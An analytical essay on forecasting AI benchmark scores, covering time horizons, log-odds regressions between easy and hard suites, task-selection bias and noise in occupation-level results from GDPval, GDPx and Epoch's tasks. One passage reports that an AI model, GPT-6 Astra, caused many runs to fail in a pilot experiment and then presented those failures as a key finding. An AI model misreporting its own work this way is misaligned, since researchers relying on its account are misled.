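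This doesn't undermine the historical trend. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted their capability estimates without converting them into human time, the result was almost identical to METR's chart after rescaling. It is a problem for extrapolation, though, because METR's tasks only go up to about 30 hours. Another flat stretch beyond that length would make horizons leap with little real progress, and a steep stretch would make them stall. The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite, it judged that the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty and so showed a slightly different trend.

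Outside programming, human completion time is less closely related to difficulty for AI. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a suite of computer tasks carried out through the screen, reports that 76.3% of the tasks that take a skilled user more than two hours were hard for AI agents. But so were 44.4% of those that take less than half an hour, many because they require close attention to what is on the screen. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found only a low correlation between human time and AI success on questions about videos.

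### Text tasks graded by workers

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test outside software. The researchers selected tasks from the O*NET database for which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of a worker's time. GPT-5 turned these into specific, self-contained assignments of about 150 words. Their data cover 6,648 O*NET tasks, 12,078 assignments and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025.

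People with at least six months' experience in the occupation graded the answers from 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written them. A grade of 7 or more means a manager would accept the answer without edits. Across all models, 60% of the answers met that standard. The graders also reported how long the assignment would take a person, and the median was 2.75 hours.

Assignment length had little effect on success. When an assignment took ten times as long, the log-odds of success fell by 0.27, which lowers a 60% success rate to 53%. In half of the 22 job families, Mertens and colleagues couldn't distinguish the slope from zero. They calculated a slope four times as steep from METR's data, 1.08, and it was still 0.99 without the shortest tasks.

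Graders guessed how long the tasks would take a person, and errors in those guesses could flatten the slope. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the typical guess would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole gap, which they consider implausible. They think a more likely reason is that their tasks often lack a definite right answer, while METR's mostly have one.

The format of the test may also be responsible. Models had to answer in no more than 700 words, though a tenth of the assignments supposedly take a person 25 hours or more. A person may need days to produce 700 words because of the reading, meetings and checking that come first, but the assignment already supplies the results of that work. Mertens and colleagues argue that the word limit should, if anything, have hurt the models on long tasks. But graders may also be too quick to accept a competent page and a half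 as a replacement for a week's work.

Newer models improved by about the same amount on short and long assignments. The success rate of the best models on 1.5-hour assignments rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Mertens and colleagues extend the trend in log-odds to project success rates of 88% to 97% on most of the assignments by 2030, depending on length. They project 85% to 96% for work at least as good as an average worker's, and 78% to 91% for superior work.

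They regard these projections as an upper bound, because growth in computing power may slow. The projections also assume that scores can approach 100%, which requires graders to accept nearly all good work. The projections apply only to text tasks that include all the information needed to complete them.

### What a shallow slope does to a forecast

Progress looks much faster when Mertens and colleagues express the same data in hours. The length of task that models can complete at a fixed success rate doubled every 2.7 months. Over the fifteen months in which success on 1.5-hour tasks rose by ten percentage points, the length of task that models complete 60% of the time grew about 47-fold, from 1.5 hours to roughly 70.

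Both figures describe the same upward shift of the same line. On a chart of success against length, a nearly flat line has to move up only slightly for the point where it crosses 60% to move far to the right. Doubling the length of an assignment costs just 0.08 in log-odds, or about two percentage points, so a model that gains two points has doubled its horizon. The general rule is

doubling time = 0.30 × slope / yearly gain in log-odds,

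where the slope is the drop in log-odds for a tenfold increase in length, and 0.30 is the base-10 logarithm of 2. A doubling time of 2.7 months with a slope of 0.27 implies a gain of about 0.36 a year. The table shows what that same gain would look like with steeper slopes. The last column has the slope of a METR curve with β = 1, which is 2.30 per tenfold increase.

| | Worker-graded tasks (slope 0.27) | METR's data as Mertens and colleagues fit them (1.08) | METR curve with β = 1 (2.30) |
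|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks ten times as long, starting from 60% | 53% | 34% | 13% |
| Success rate needed to double a 60% horizon | 62% | 67% | 75% |
| Doubling time if log-odds rise by 0.36 a year | 2.7 months | 11 months | 23 months |
| 80% horizon as a fraction of the 50% horizon | 1/136,000 | 1/19 | 1/4 |

A doubling time of 2.7 months therefore doesn't show that AI is improving faster at office work than at software. The doubling time would be 11 months if success fell with task length as steeply as in the middle column. Mertens and colleagues make the same point with an extreme example, a nearly flat curve that barely moves but has a very short doubling time. They prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates.

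A shallow slope also magnifies errors. If lenient graders raise every 60% success rate to 62%, the 60% horizon doubles. With a METR curve of slope 1, the same two-point increase would lengthen it by less than 10%. A horizon also means little on its own when the slope is shallow. In the bottom row, a model with a 50% horizon of a thousand hours would have an 80% horizon of under half a minute.

### Freelance projects and the missing slope

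When the Center for AI Safety grouped Remote Labor Index projects by how long professionals had taken, each model's pass rate stayed flat or rose slightly with length. So there is no length at which success drops to 50%, and the Center decided against reporting time horizons. AI still can't do some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game, yet current models finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours.

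The best model's 15.8% is only 38 of 240 projects, but a slope as steep as METR's would still be hard to miss. Given the suite's mean and median times and the log-normal spread that the Center describes, a typical project in the longer half takes about six times as long as one in the shorter half. With β = 1, about 32 of the 38 successes should fall in the shorter half and 6 in the longer. With the slope that Mertens and colleagues found, the split would be about 21 to 17, which is too close to even to detect with so few projects. The results from the two suites are therefore compatible. Length may matter a little for freelance projects, but far less than it does for METR's tasks.

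Among projects of the same type, longer ones are surely harder for AI, since a two-minute animation gives a system more chances to fail than a one-minute animation. But the suite includes animations, floor plans and audio edits, and the differences between these kinds of work seem to matter much more than length. Knowing that the suite's unsolved projects are long therefore gives a forecaster almost no help in predicting when AI will complete them.

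### Judging difficulty from first principles

Ege Erdil, who has written about AI timelines for Epoch AI, proposes judging from first principles how hard a task is for AI. One can ask what abilities the task requires and whether current training methods are likely to produce them. Relevant questions include whether there is plenty of recorded human work to learn from, whether a computer can check the result so that a model can practice by trial and error, and whether the task requires fine perception or real-time reactions. Such questions would distinguish coding from playtesting a game, while human completion time does not.

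First-principles reasoning about difficulty yields neither a number nor a date. Two well-informed people can weigh the same considerations differently, and it is easy to explain why a task was hard once the results are in. In the grades that Mertens and colleagues collected, text tasks from installation, maintenance and repair had the highest success rate of any job family, at 69.0%, against 63.9% for office and administrative support. A person asked in advance might well have expected language models to have more trouble with installation and repair than with office administration. To find out whether first-principles judgments predict difficulty better than human completion time does, forecasters would have to write down their rankings before the tests, then compare both the rankings and the human times with the results.

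One could also combine the two approaches, using reasoning about the kind of work to sort tasks into groups and human time to rank the tasks within each group. The experiments that lengthen a single task suggest that this should work if the groups are narrow enough. Job families are evidently too broad, since Mertens and colleagues found a slope of just 0.29 even among the computer and mathematical occupations.

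## Predicting scores on a harder suite from an easier one

If several AI systems have attempted both an easy suite and a hard one, a forecaster can fit a line to their paired scores and use it to estimate a new system's score on the hard suite from its score on the easy one. This method doesn't need a stand-in for difficulty.

### How the regression works

Each system is a point on a chart, with its score on the easy suite on the horizontal axis and its score on the hard suite on the vertical axis. The forecaster converts both scores to log-odds, written L here, and fits a straight line:

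L_hard = a + b × L_easy.

To predict a new system's score on the hard suite, the forecaster puts its log-odds on the easy suite into this equation and converts the result back into a percentage.

A straight line makes sense if a single capability C drives both scores. The formula for a whole suite gives L = α(C − D), with a different slope α and difficulty D for each suite. Combining the two equations eliminates C:

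L_hard = (α_hard / α_easy) × L_easy − α_hard × (D_hard − D_easy).

So b is the ratio of the suites' slopes, and a depends on how much harder the hard suite is. The table shows the case where b is 1 and a is −3.

| Easy suite | Log-odds, easy | Log-odds, hard | Hard suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.0% | 0 | −3 | 5% |
| 73.1% | 1 | −2 | 12% |
| 88.1% | 2 | −1 | 27% |
| 95.3% | 3 | 0 | 50% |
| 98.2% | 4 | 1 | 73% |

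When both scores are plotted as percentages, the hard score rises slowly at first and then steeply. It gains 22 points as the easy score goes from 50% to 88%, and another 46 as the easy score goes from 88% to 98%.

This also makes an easy suite a poor predictor once it nears saturation. On the line above, a system that scores 97% on the easy suite should score 62% on the hard one, and a system that scores 98% should score 71%. If the easy suite has a hundred tasks, one lucky success or faulty task moves the forecast by nine points.

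The line contains no dates, so a forecaster has to extend the easy suite's trend before predicting next year's score on the hard suite. Any error in that trend carries over to the prediction.

### From image classifiers to language models

The method became popular through research on image classifiers. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested whether classifiers had merely become good at one famous test. They collected new test images for ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy dropped by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the classifiers stayed in nearly the same order and their scores lay close to a line. Each additional point on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 additional points on the new one.

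Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found similar lines for many other pairs of image tests, using a transformation almost the same as log-odds. They also found exceptions, such as a test of spotting tumors in tissue slides from a hospital not in the training data. Teney and colleagues (2022) later described real datasets on which classifiers that did better on the familiar test did worse on the unfamiliar one.

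A new kind of system can also score far from the line fitted to older ones. OpenAI's CLIP learned from captioned images on the web instead of ImageNet's labels. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) reported that it scored 76% on ImageNet, the same as an older classifier called ResNet-101. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that researchers chose because an earlier classifier mislabeled them, ResNet-101 scored 3% and CLIP scored 77%. A line fitted to classifiers trained on ImageNet would have predicted a very low score for CLIP too.

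Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) applied the approach to language models in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They reduced each model's results on standard tests to a few numbers, then fitted an S-curve to predict its score on a harder test from those numbers. Curves fitted to weaker models predicted fairly well how GPT-4 would do on tasks that require a series of actions, even though the standard tests contained only questions.

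### Prediction errors on unseen suites

Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, tested such predictions on a much larger scale. They ran 65 language models on 109,564 questions from 27 published benchmarks, which they divided into 163 small suites. In each of 20 random splits, they used 55 models' answers to estimate how hard every question was and which abilities it drew on. For each of the other ten models, they then used its answers to a few questions from some of the suites to predict its scores on questions it had not yet answered.

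They distinguished "interpolation", which is predicting a model's score on new questions from suites it has already sampled, from "extrapolation", which is predicting its score on suites it has not seen. On 112 unseen suites, the average error was under 7 percentage points after 16 questions, chosen one at a time based on the model's earlier answers. After 128 questions, it was under 6 points. Some of that error is noise in the scores themselves, because each suite's score came from 128 held-out questions. With that many questions, the score of a model with a true success rate of 50% differs from 50% by an average of 3.5 points.

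A formula that gives each model a general ability plus a few more specific ones predicted scores on unseen suites better than a formula that gives each model a single number. The choice of formula mattered much less on suites that had already been sampled. Drawing the same number of questions from a wider variety of suites also tended to improve the predictions. A forecaster should therefore prefer a few questions from each of many easy suites to many questions from one.

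Krumdick and colleagues also tried a separate regression across models for each target suite. It did better than their formula only once the new model had answered about a thousand questions.

An error of 6 or 7 points is too optimistic for a forecast about a hard new suite. Krumdick and colleagues split the suites at random, so the unseen ones were no harder on average than the rest, and they already had 55 other models' answers to the unseen questions. They also chose the test models at random, so predictions could usually draw on both stronger and weaker models. Someone forecasting how next year's best system will do on a suite that today's systems mostly fail is dealing with a harder suite and has no stronger models to draw on. The main results also leave out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, although a preliminary check suggested that the findings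 hold for them.

### OpenAI's success rates by task length

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) provides figures for a small test of how to predict gains on harder tasks from gains on easier ones. It estimates how often AI agents at the company complete research tasks on their own. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

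A forecaster who knew all of these numbers except the 35% could estimate it from the shorter tasks' improvement in three ways. The success rate on the shorter tasks doubled, and doubling the longer tasks' starting rate of 13% gives 26%. The shorter tasks' rate also rose by 23 percentage points, and adding 23 points to 13% gives 36%. In log-odds, it rose by 1.05, from −1.21 to −0.16. Adding 1.05 to the longer tasks' starting value of −1.90 gives −0.85, or 30%.

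Adding percentage points came closest, but it can't be the right rule in general, because adding the same 23 points would take a suite from 90% to 113%. The table applies the gain from 23% to 46% to harder suites with different starting scores.

| Starting score on the harder suite | Same ratio | Same gain in log-odds | Same gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 3% | 24% |
| 5% | 10% | 13% | 28% |
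| 13% | 26% | 30% | 36% |
| 35% | 70% | 61% | 58% |

The choice of scale therefore matters most when the harder suite starts near zero. A forecaster who chose percentage points because that scale worked on OpenAI's data would expect a suite at 1% to reach 24%, eight times the log-odds forecast.

The log-odds forecast of 30% assumes that b is 1. The longer tasks gained 1.28 in log-odds, so a b of about 1.22 would have given the right forecast. A forecaster would have needed earlier pairs of scores to estimate that value. The gap between the shorter and longer tasks also narrowed. In March, doubling the length of a task lowered the log-odds of success by 0.69, as on a METR curve with a slope of 1. By October, it lowered them by 0.46, as on a curve with a slope of 0.66.

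That change could be due to sampling error. If each of the four percentages came from 400 tasks, the difference between gains of 1.05 and 1.28 would be only about one standard error. Even with perfect measurements, any two pairs of scores lie on a straight line, whatever scale the forecaster uses, so it would take a third pair to test whether the relationship is linear on that scale.

The more basic problem is that researchers gave the agents whatever work they wanted done, rather than fixed sets of tasks. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) relays OpenAI's warning that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the rise. Researchers who learn what agents are good at may give them more of that work, which raises the success rate, or they may trust better agents with harder work, which lowers it.

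Success rates differ enough between kinds of work that a change in the mix can raise the overall rate even if no agent improves. Agents completed 79% of assignments to monitor training runs but only 25% of assignments to write inference and serving code, which runs finished models. If researchers delegated equal amounts of each, agents would complete 52% overall. With 70% monitoring and 30% coding, they would complete 63%.

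Some evidence suggests a shift like this. OpenAI's September report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), notes that agents' work on monitoring and technical help had grown markedly since January. According to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), agents answered technical questions successfully 72% of the time. So agents do well at two of the kinds of work that grew. But these figures cover tasks of all lengths, so they don't show how much the mix changed among tasks of two to four hours.

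How OpenAI judged success adds further uncertainty. For the September report, an AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI excluded unclear results. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in that report had needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI revised its method for the November report, so a forecaster can't simply join the two series.

### Hard suites with scores near zero

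*GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a benchmark whose scores forecasters would like to predict reliably. The benchmark comes from SemiAnalysis, a firm that analyzes the chip and AI industries. It covers 11 fields, including chip design, finance and law, in which the firm expects the most capable AI to be worth the most money. When it came out on November 2, 2026, the best model scored 12%, and nearly every model scored exactly zero on the finance and legal tasks.

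A score of zero has no finite log-odds, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Leaving out the systems that scored zero biases the line upward, because weak systems that got lucky stay in. A common fix is to add half a success and half a failure to every result. But zero out of 19 then becomes 2.5%, while zero out of 200 becomes 0.25%, so the point's position depends only on the number of tasks.

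Fitting the counts of successes and failures directly is better because it treats a zero as an outcome that many different success rates could produce. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report 206 tasks in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, or about 19 per field if the tasks are evenly divided. A system with a 10% chance of success on each of 19 legal tasks would fail all of them about one time in seven, while one with a 0.1% chance would almost always do so.

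These possibilities lead to different forecasts. If the next models gain 1.05 in log-odds, as OpenAI's agents did on the shorter tasks, a true success rate of 10% would rise to 24%, a rate of 1% to about 3%, and a rate of 0.1% to about 0.3%. A forecaster can't tell from the easy suite which of these to expect, because the line's position at the bottom depends on the missing scores.

Some low scores on GDPx also have little to do with ability. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra have safety classifiers, which block requests that look dangerous and sometimes interfere with tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. Kan and colleagues therefore also publish a ranking without those three fields. In a regression on the full scores, both models' scores would be too low for their ability, and a forecaster could mistake the effect of a company's safety policy for a limit on what its model can do.

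### Tasks kept because current models fail them

People who build a hard suite often test candidate tasks on current models and discard the ones the models complete. Kan and colleagues stress that it takes expertise to write a finance or cybersecurity task that the best models solve less than 20% of the time and that is hard for the right reasons. This suggests they aimed for tasks of roughly that difficulty.

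Selecting tasks this way changes the relationship between the suites even if the tasks have no flaws. Suppose two models each have a 90% chance of passing any task in one half of the candidate pool and a 10% chance of passing any task in the other half, so both score about 50%. The builder runs one of the models once and keeps only the tasks it failed. About a tenth of these are tasks it had a 90% chance of passing. The model's recorded score on the new suite is 0%, but it would score about 18% on a second run, as would the other model on its first.

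A forecaster who includes the recorded 0% in the regression will put the line too low, and one who compares it with the next model's score will see progress where there was none. Running each candidate task many times before discarding any would remove most of this error, but the suite would still be biased against the particular models the builder used, because other models may have different weaknesses. ImageNet-A is an extreme case, since its images were selected because one kind of classifier got them wrong, and CLIP got many of them right.

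Builders can have the same effect by removing tasks later. Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's regular work for its Epoch Automation Reports. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) say in *We tried to automate Epoch* that they dropped a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 now usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try. Dropping it makes sense for finding out what models still can't do, but anyone who extends the series has to put the task back, or the average will understate progress. In October 2026 the suite had 11 tasks and the top models averaged 65%, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. If all tasks count equally, adding a twelfth with a perfect score would raise that average to 68%.

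### When the harder suite requires something new

Unlike most easier suites, the Automation Reports also require models to gather the context for a task themselves and use tools, as Epoch's employees do. The tasks include designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. Hong and colleagues grade the results against the standards they apply to human work. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to AI.

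The two leaders, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average, but Hong and colleagues would have rejected every deliverable or sent it back for revision. In a pilot experiment, for example, Astra allowed the models it was testing too few tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Astra shared first place on Epoch's capability index at the time, and the later leaders that Hong tested also fell short.

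A strong general score can fail to carry over in this way because a new requirement adds a second condition for success. Suppose a system finds the right context 30% of the time and, when it does, completes 20% of the tasks, for a score of 6%. If it improves to completing 90% of tasks once it has the context, a line with a b of 1 from a suite that measures only that skill would predict a rise from 6% to 70%. The actual score would be 27%, and it could never exceed 30% unless the system got better at finding context. The line would predict too low a score if a new model learned to find context reliably, because the model's score could triple with no change on the easy suite.

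Researchers can find out which part is limiting a system by running the same tasks twice, once with the context supplied and once without.

Requiring complete success has a similar effect. Suppose a deliverable must satisfy 20 criteria, and a system meets each one independently with the same probability. A system that meets 65% of the criteria would produce a flawless deliverable about once in 5,500 attempts. At 90% it would do so 12% of the time, at 95% about 36%, and at 99% about 82%. The relationship is curved even in log-odds, steep at first and flatter later. In practice, a system that understands an assignment is likely to meet many criteria together, so the criteria are not independent and the real curve should be gentler. Even so, a rubric score of 65% is weak evidence of how soon Epoch could accept the work without revision.

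Ramez Naam, a technology writer, makes a comparison of this kind with OpenAI's research tasks in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He observes that METR's 80% time horizon has doubled with about every five points on Epoch's capability index, and he uses this relationship to estimate that current models have a horizon of almost nine hours. That is 33 times the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time at OpenAI, which he puts at 16 minutes after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools.

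The factor of 33 exaggerates the method's error, because it compares task lengths and success falls slowly with length. OpenAI's October figures, extended slightly to nine-hour tasks, imply a success rate of about 30%, where the index predicts 80%. Part of this gap may come from how people measured the times. Naam notes that METR's times are for generally skilled programmers, and that an expert in the relevant field might be as much as ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates refer to such experts, METR's nine hours correspond to less than one hour on OpenAI's scale, where the success rate would be about 65%. The prediction would then be about 15 percentage points too high instead of 50.

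## Whether a straight line across occupations supports extrapolation

When forecasters use scores on an easy suite to predict scores on a hard one, each point on the chart is an AI system. They can also make each point an occupation, such as lawyers or editors, and plot one AI system's average score on that occupation's tasks. This is tempting because they don't have to wait for more models. GDPval covers 44 occupations, so one round of testing gives them 44 points to draw a line through on the day a model comes out.

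What such a line can predict depends on what is on its axes.

### Three lines with occupations as the points

A model-to-model line has an older model's occupation-level scores on the horizontal axis and a newer model's on the vertical axis. If researchers have tested both models on most occupations but only the older one on paralegals, they can use the line to estimate the newer model's score on paralegals. To predict the scores of a model that doesn't exist yet, they must also assume that it will improve on the newer model in the same way the newer model improved on the older one.

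A suite-to-suite line compares one model's scores on two suites, such as a cheap quiz and GDPval. A forecaster can use it to estimate the model's GDPval score in an occupation that has only quiz results. Both sets of scores come from the same date, so the line does not show how fast models are improving.

An exposure line has a rating of AI exposure on the horizontal axis. These ratings estimate how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up, usually based on descriptions of the work. For an occupation that has a rating but no test results, the line gives a rough score as of the date of the scores used to fit it.

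### Patterns across occupations and changes over time

Suppose occupations with an exposure rating 10 points higher tend to score 6 points higher on GDPval. An occupation's score won't necessarily rise by 6 points when its own rating rises by 10. Differences between occupations that hardly change from year to year, such as how much of the work happens on a computer, can produce a straight line across them. Next year's scores will rise because the models are better, and the line doesn't show how fast that will happen.

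Two models' scores can fall close to a straight line across fields even when the later model shows no overall improvement. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) introduced BusinessCaseBench, a set of 615 questions based on business-school cases. An AI judge grades each answer against a checklist drawn from the instructor's solution and gives partial credit. Across the 16 disciplines with at least five questions, the scores of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the later Claude Fable 5 have a correlation of 0.80, and the line through them has a slope of about 1.1. Yet Fable 5 scored 88.0% overall, compared with 88.4% for Sonnet 4.6.

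A pattern across occupations describes change over time if the occupations are at different stages of the same path. Ecologists make this assumption when they compare forests of different ages to infer how one forest develops, a method called space-for-time substitution. For AI scores, the assumption holds if every occupation follows the same curve as capability rises and differs only in difficulty. If one occupation is one unit harder than another, its score after capability rises by one unit will then equal the easier one's score today. To predict when that will happen, the forecaster needs a separate estimate of how fast capability is rising.

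For a suite-to-suite line, the condition is stricter. Suppose an occupation has difficulty D_A on suite A and D_B on suite B, and the suites have slopes α_A and α_B. As capability rises, the occupation's two scores in log-odds move along a line with slope α_B / α_A, just as in a regression across AI systems. The line across occupations at a single date has slope

(α_B / α_A) × k,

where k is how much D_B rises, on average, when D_A is one unit higher. The two slopes are equal only if k is 1, meaning that an occupation one unit harder on suite A is typically also one unit harder on suite B.

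If k is 0.5 and both suites have a slope of 1, the line across occupations is half as steep as the path each occupation follows. An occupation that scores 50% on suite A and 27% on suite B will score 88% on A and 73% on B after capability rises by two units. A forecaster who knew the 88% score on A and used the line across occupations would predict 50% on B.

Checking the condition requires results from at least two dates. Patel and colleagues ran four OpenAI models, released over about two years, on the same questions. From GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.4, the overall score rose from 63.9% to 87.2%, a gain of 1.35 in log-odds. The log-odds gains were larger in finance (1.42, from 54.4% to 83.1%), accounting (1.58, from 58.4% to 87.2%) and economics (2.21, from 62.0% to 93.7%). Patel and colleagues single out these three disciplines for their large gains, and economics has only 24 questions, so some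 of the difference may be luck. Still, the figures give little support to the idea that all disciplines improve by the same amount in log-odds.

The same data show why a forecaster can't simply reuse the line from one pair of models to predict the next release. From GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4.1, the overall score rose by 0.86 in log-odds, to 80.7%. Another gain of that size would have put GPT-5 at 91%, but it scored 84.9%. Releases are unevenly spaced in time. GPT-5 came out only four months after GPT-4.1, which came out a year or more after GPT-4 Turbo.

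### Curvature

A straight line in percentages can give wrong predictions even if scores improve equally in all occupations. Suppose a newer model gains one unit of log-odds over an older one in each of five occupations. The last column of the table shows what a forecaster would predict by drawing a line through the 30% and 70% points.

| Older model | Newer model | Straight line through the 30% and 70% points |
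|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23.2% | 37.5% |
| 30% | 53.8% | 53.8% |
| 50% | 73.1% | 70.1% |
| 70% | 86.4% | 86.4% |
| 90% | 96.1% | 102.7% |

The line is three points off in the middle, but it is 14 points too high for the hardest occupation and predicts an impossible score for the easiest. The best-fitting line through all five points still predicts 102% for the easiest occupation, even though it accounts for 95% of the variance in the newer model's scores, which most people would consider an excellent fit.

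All three occupations made the same gain in log-odds, but the percentages can make the hardest one seem to be falling behind and the middle one seem to be catching up with the easiest. The gap between the occupations that started at 10% and 50% grows from 40 points to 50, while the gap between those that started at 50% and 90% shrinks from 40 points to 23.

In log-odds, the five points lie exactly on a line with slope 1 and intercept 1. Converting real scores to log-odds will straighten the curve only if the gains are about equal on that scale. There is no similar reason to expect a straight line between exposure ratings and the log-odds of scores, because an exposure rating is not a score.

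### Noise from small samples

An occupation-level score is an average over a few tasks, and a different choice of tasks would have given a different average. If an occupation's true success rate is p and its suite has n tasks, each of which the system either completes or fails, the standard error of the score is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

GDPval's open set has 220 tasks for 44 occupations, or five each. If an occupation's score is near 50%, its standard error is about 22 percentage points with five tasks and about 9 points with the full set's 30.

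Patwardhan and colleagues' own results for the open set are somewhat more precise, because each system received nine verdicts per task. If a system's chance of winning varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 30 points, and the verdicts are independent, the standard error is about 15 points. But more verdicts don't make the chosen tasks more representative of an occupation. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, a news article about GDPval, gives the example of a recreation worker. A camp director might consider managing activities and renting equipment typical, while someone at a city community center might spend more time on scheduling and paperwork.

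With five tasks per occupation and one verdict per task, an occupation's score can only change in steps of 20 points. If the true rate were 60% in all 44 occupations, chance alone would put about three of them at 20% and another three at 100%, which would look like a large difference between occupations.

Noise in the scores on the horizontal axis also flattens a fitted line. An occupation with a very low score is probably one that was both hard and unlucky, so its score on another set of tasks will tend to be closer to the average. If V is the variance of the occupations' true scores and E is the variance due to noise, then

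fitted slope = true slope × V / (V + E).

If the true scores average 50% with a standard deviation of 15 points, a true slope of 1 is measured as about 0.33 with five tasks per occupation and 0.75 with thirty. This assumes that the scores on the two axes come from different tasks.

The flattened slope can predict a newer model's scores from an older model's measured scores, but applying it again to those predictions gives the wrong answer. Suppose a newer model is 10 points better in every occupation, so that the average rises from 50% to 60%. On a line with a slope of a third, an occupation where the older model scored 20% should score 50% with the newer model, and one where it scored 80% should score 70%. These estimates are sensible because much of the original 60-point gap was luck. If the forecaster then uses the same slope for another 10-point improvement, the estimates become 67% and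 73%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 7, and the weak occupation appears to be catching up. The true gap should have stayed at 20 points, because the first step had already removed the effect of luck.

### When both models face the same tasks

Researchers usually test both models on the same tasks, which can inflate the correlation between the models' scores across occupations. If an occupation's five tasks happen to be easy, both models score well. Suppose all occupations are equally hard on average, and half of the variance in results on individual tasks comes from differences in task difficulty that affect both models equally. The two models' occupation-level scores will then have a correlation of 0.5, even though knowing the occupation doesn't help predict results on new tasks. If each model had faced its own random set of tasks, the correlation would be zero.

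This shared luck helps in forecasting the next model's score on the same five tasks, since the tasks will still be easy. It is misleading only if the forecaster treats the score as a measure of performance across the whole occupation.

On BusinessCaseBench, the average score of GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview ranged from 80.1% in marketing and sales to 95.0% in business and government relations. Much the same disciplines were hard for all three models. Patel and colleagues report a Kendall's W (a measure of agreement between rankings that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.79, which corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.69 between pairs of models. They interpret this agreement as a sign that difficulty reflects the kind of tasks in each discipline.

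However, all three models answered the same questions, and another analysis in the same paper supports a weaker conclusion. Discipline accounts for only 3.6% of the variance in scores between questions, after adjustment for the number of disciplines, while the case a question came from accounts for 22%. When Patel and colleagues used discipline to predict scores on cases left out of the fit, the predictions were no better than guessing the overall average. The differences between disciplines are larger than chance would produce, but small. The 80.1% in marketing therefore mostly reflects those 22 questions, and models could easily score higher on a new set of marketing cases than on a new set of strategy cases.

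### GDPval's results by occupation

Patwardhan and colleagues found that in some occupations every model had a low win rate, while in others several models were close to parity with the experts. The strongest models came closest to parity in the government, retail trade and wholesale trade sectors. Transformer reports that Claude Opus 4.1 matched or beat the experts on the tasks of software developers and editors, among others, and that graders usually preferred GPT-5's software work to the experts'.

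Because the samples are small, these results are better evidence about sectors than about single occupations. Most sectors have 25 tasks in the open set, so a sector's score has a standard error of up to 10 points. Every model faced the same five tasks in each occupation, so an occupation where they all did badly may be hard for AI, or its five tasks may be unusually hard.

Some of the differences between occupations probably come from task length and the type of deliverable. Win rates were highest on tasks that take an expert less than two hours, and fell steadily as tasks got longer. GPT-5 did best when the deliverable was plain text, and Claude did best on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides. A line that predicts Claude's occupation-level scores from GPT-5's would therefore tend to underestimate Claude in occupations that produce slides and overestimate it in those that produce plain text. A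 forecaster could reduce these errors by adding the type of deliverable to the regression.

Patwardhan and colleagues also report that OpenAI's models improved "roughly linearly over time" on GDPval. GPT-4o won 12.5% of its comparisons, o3 won 35.2% and GPT-5 won 39.0%. Each point on this line is one model's average over all 220 tasks, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points. That average is much more reliable than any single occupation's score, but it doesn't show how the individual occupations moved. It would rise steadily if all 44 occupations rose steadily, but also if the occupations jumped one after another, each going from 10% to 60% within a few months.

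Weighting the occupations by economic importance makes the average less precise. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a paper on how much economic value AI systems produce per unit of energy, weights each sector by its share of GDP and divides that weight among the sector's occupations by employment. Sales and management occupations get the largest weights, so luck on a few sales tasks has a large effect on the average.

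### Cheaper suites as predictors of GDPval

A cheap suite that predicted GDPval scores by occupation would save researchers money. Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, tried this with 43 of GDPval's occupations. They had a language model play a worker in each occupation and write 50 requests that a chatbot could help with. An AI judge then compared ten models' answers with those of a reference model, o3-mini. Wan and colleagues estimate that the requests cost less than $1,000 to produce, while GDPval's tasks cost more than $500,000.

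Scores on the cheap suite had an average rank correlation of 0.67 with GDPval scores for the same occupations. This figure is an average of many correlations, apparently one for each occupation, with models as the points. If so, models that do well on the cheap suite's test for lawyers also tend to do well on GDPval's legal tasks. That wouldn't show whether legal work is harder for AI than editing, so the figure wouldn't be evidence for a line between the two suites with occupations as the points.

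Two suites can rank models the same way within every occupation but rank the occupations in opposite order of difficulty for every model. Suppose that on the cheap suite, a weak model scores 20% on legal work and 60% on editing, while a strong model scores 40% and 80%. On GDPval, the weak model scores 60% on legal work and 20% on editing, and the strong model scores 80% and 40%. The strong model scores higher in both occupations on both suites, but legal work is harder for both models on the cheap suite and editing is harder for both on GDPval.

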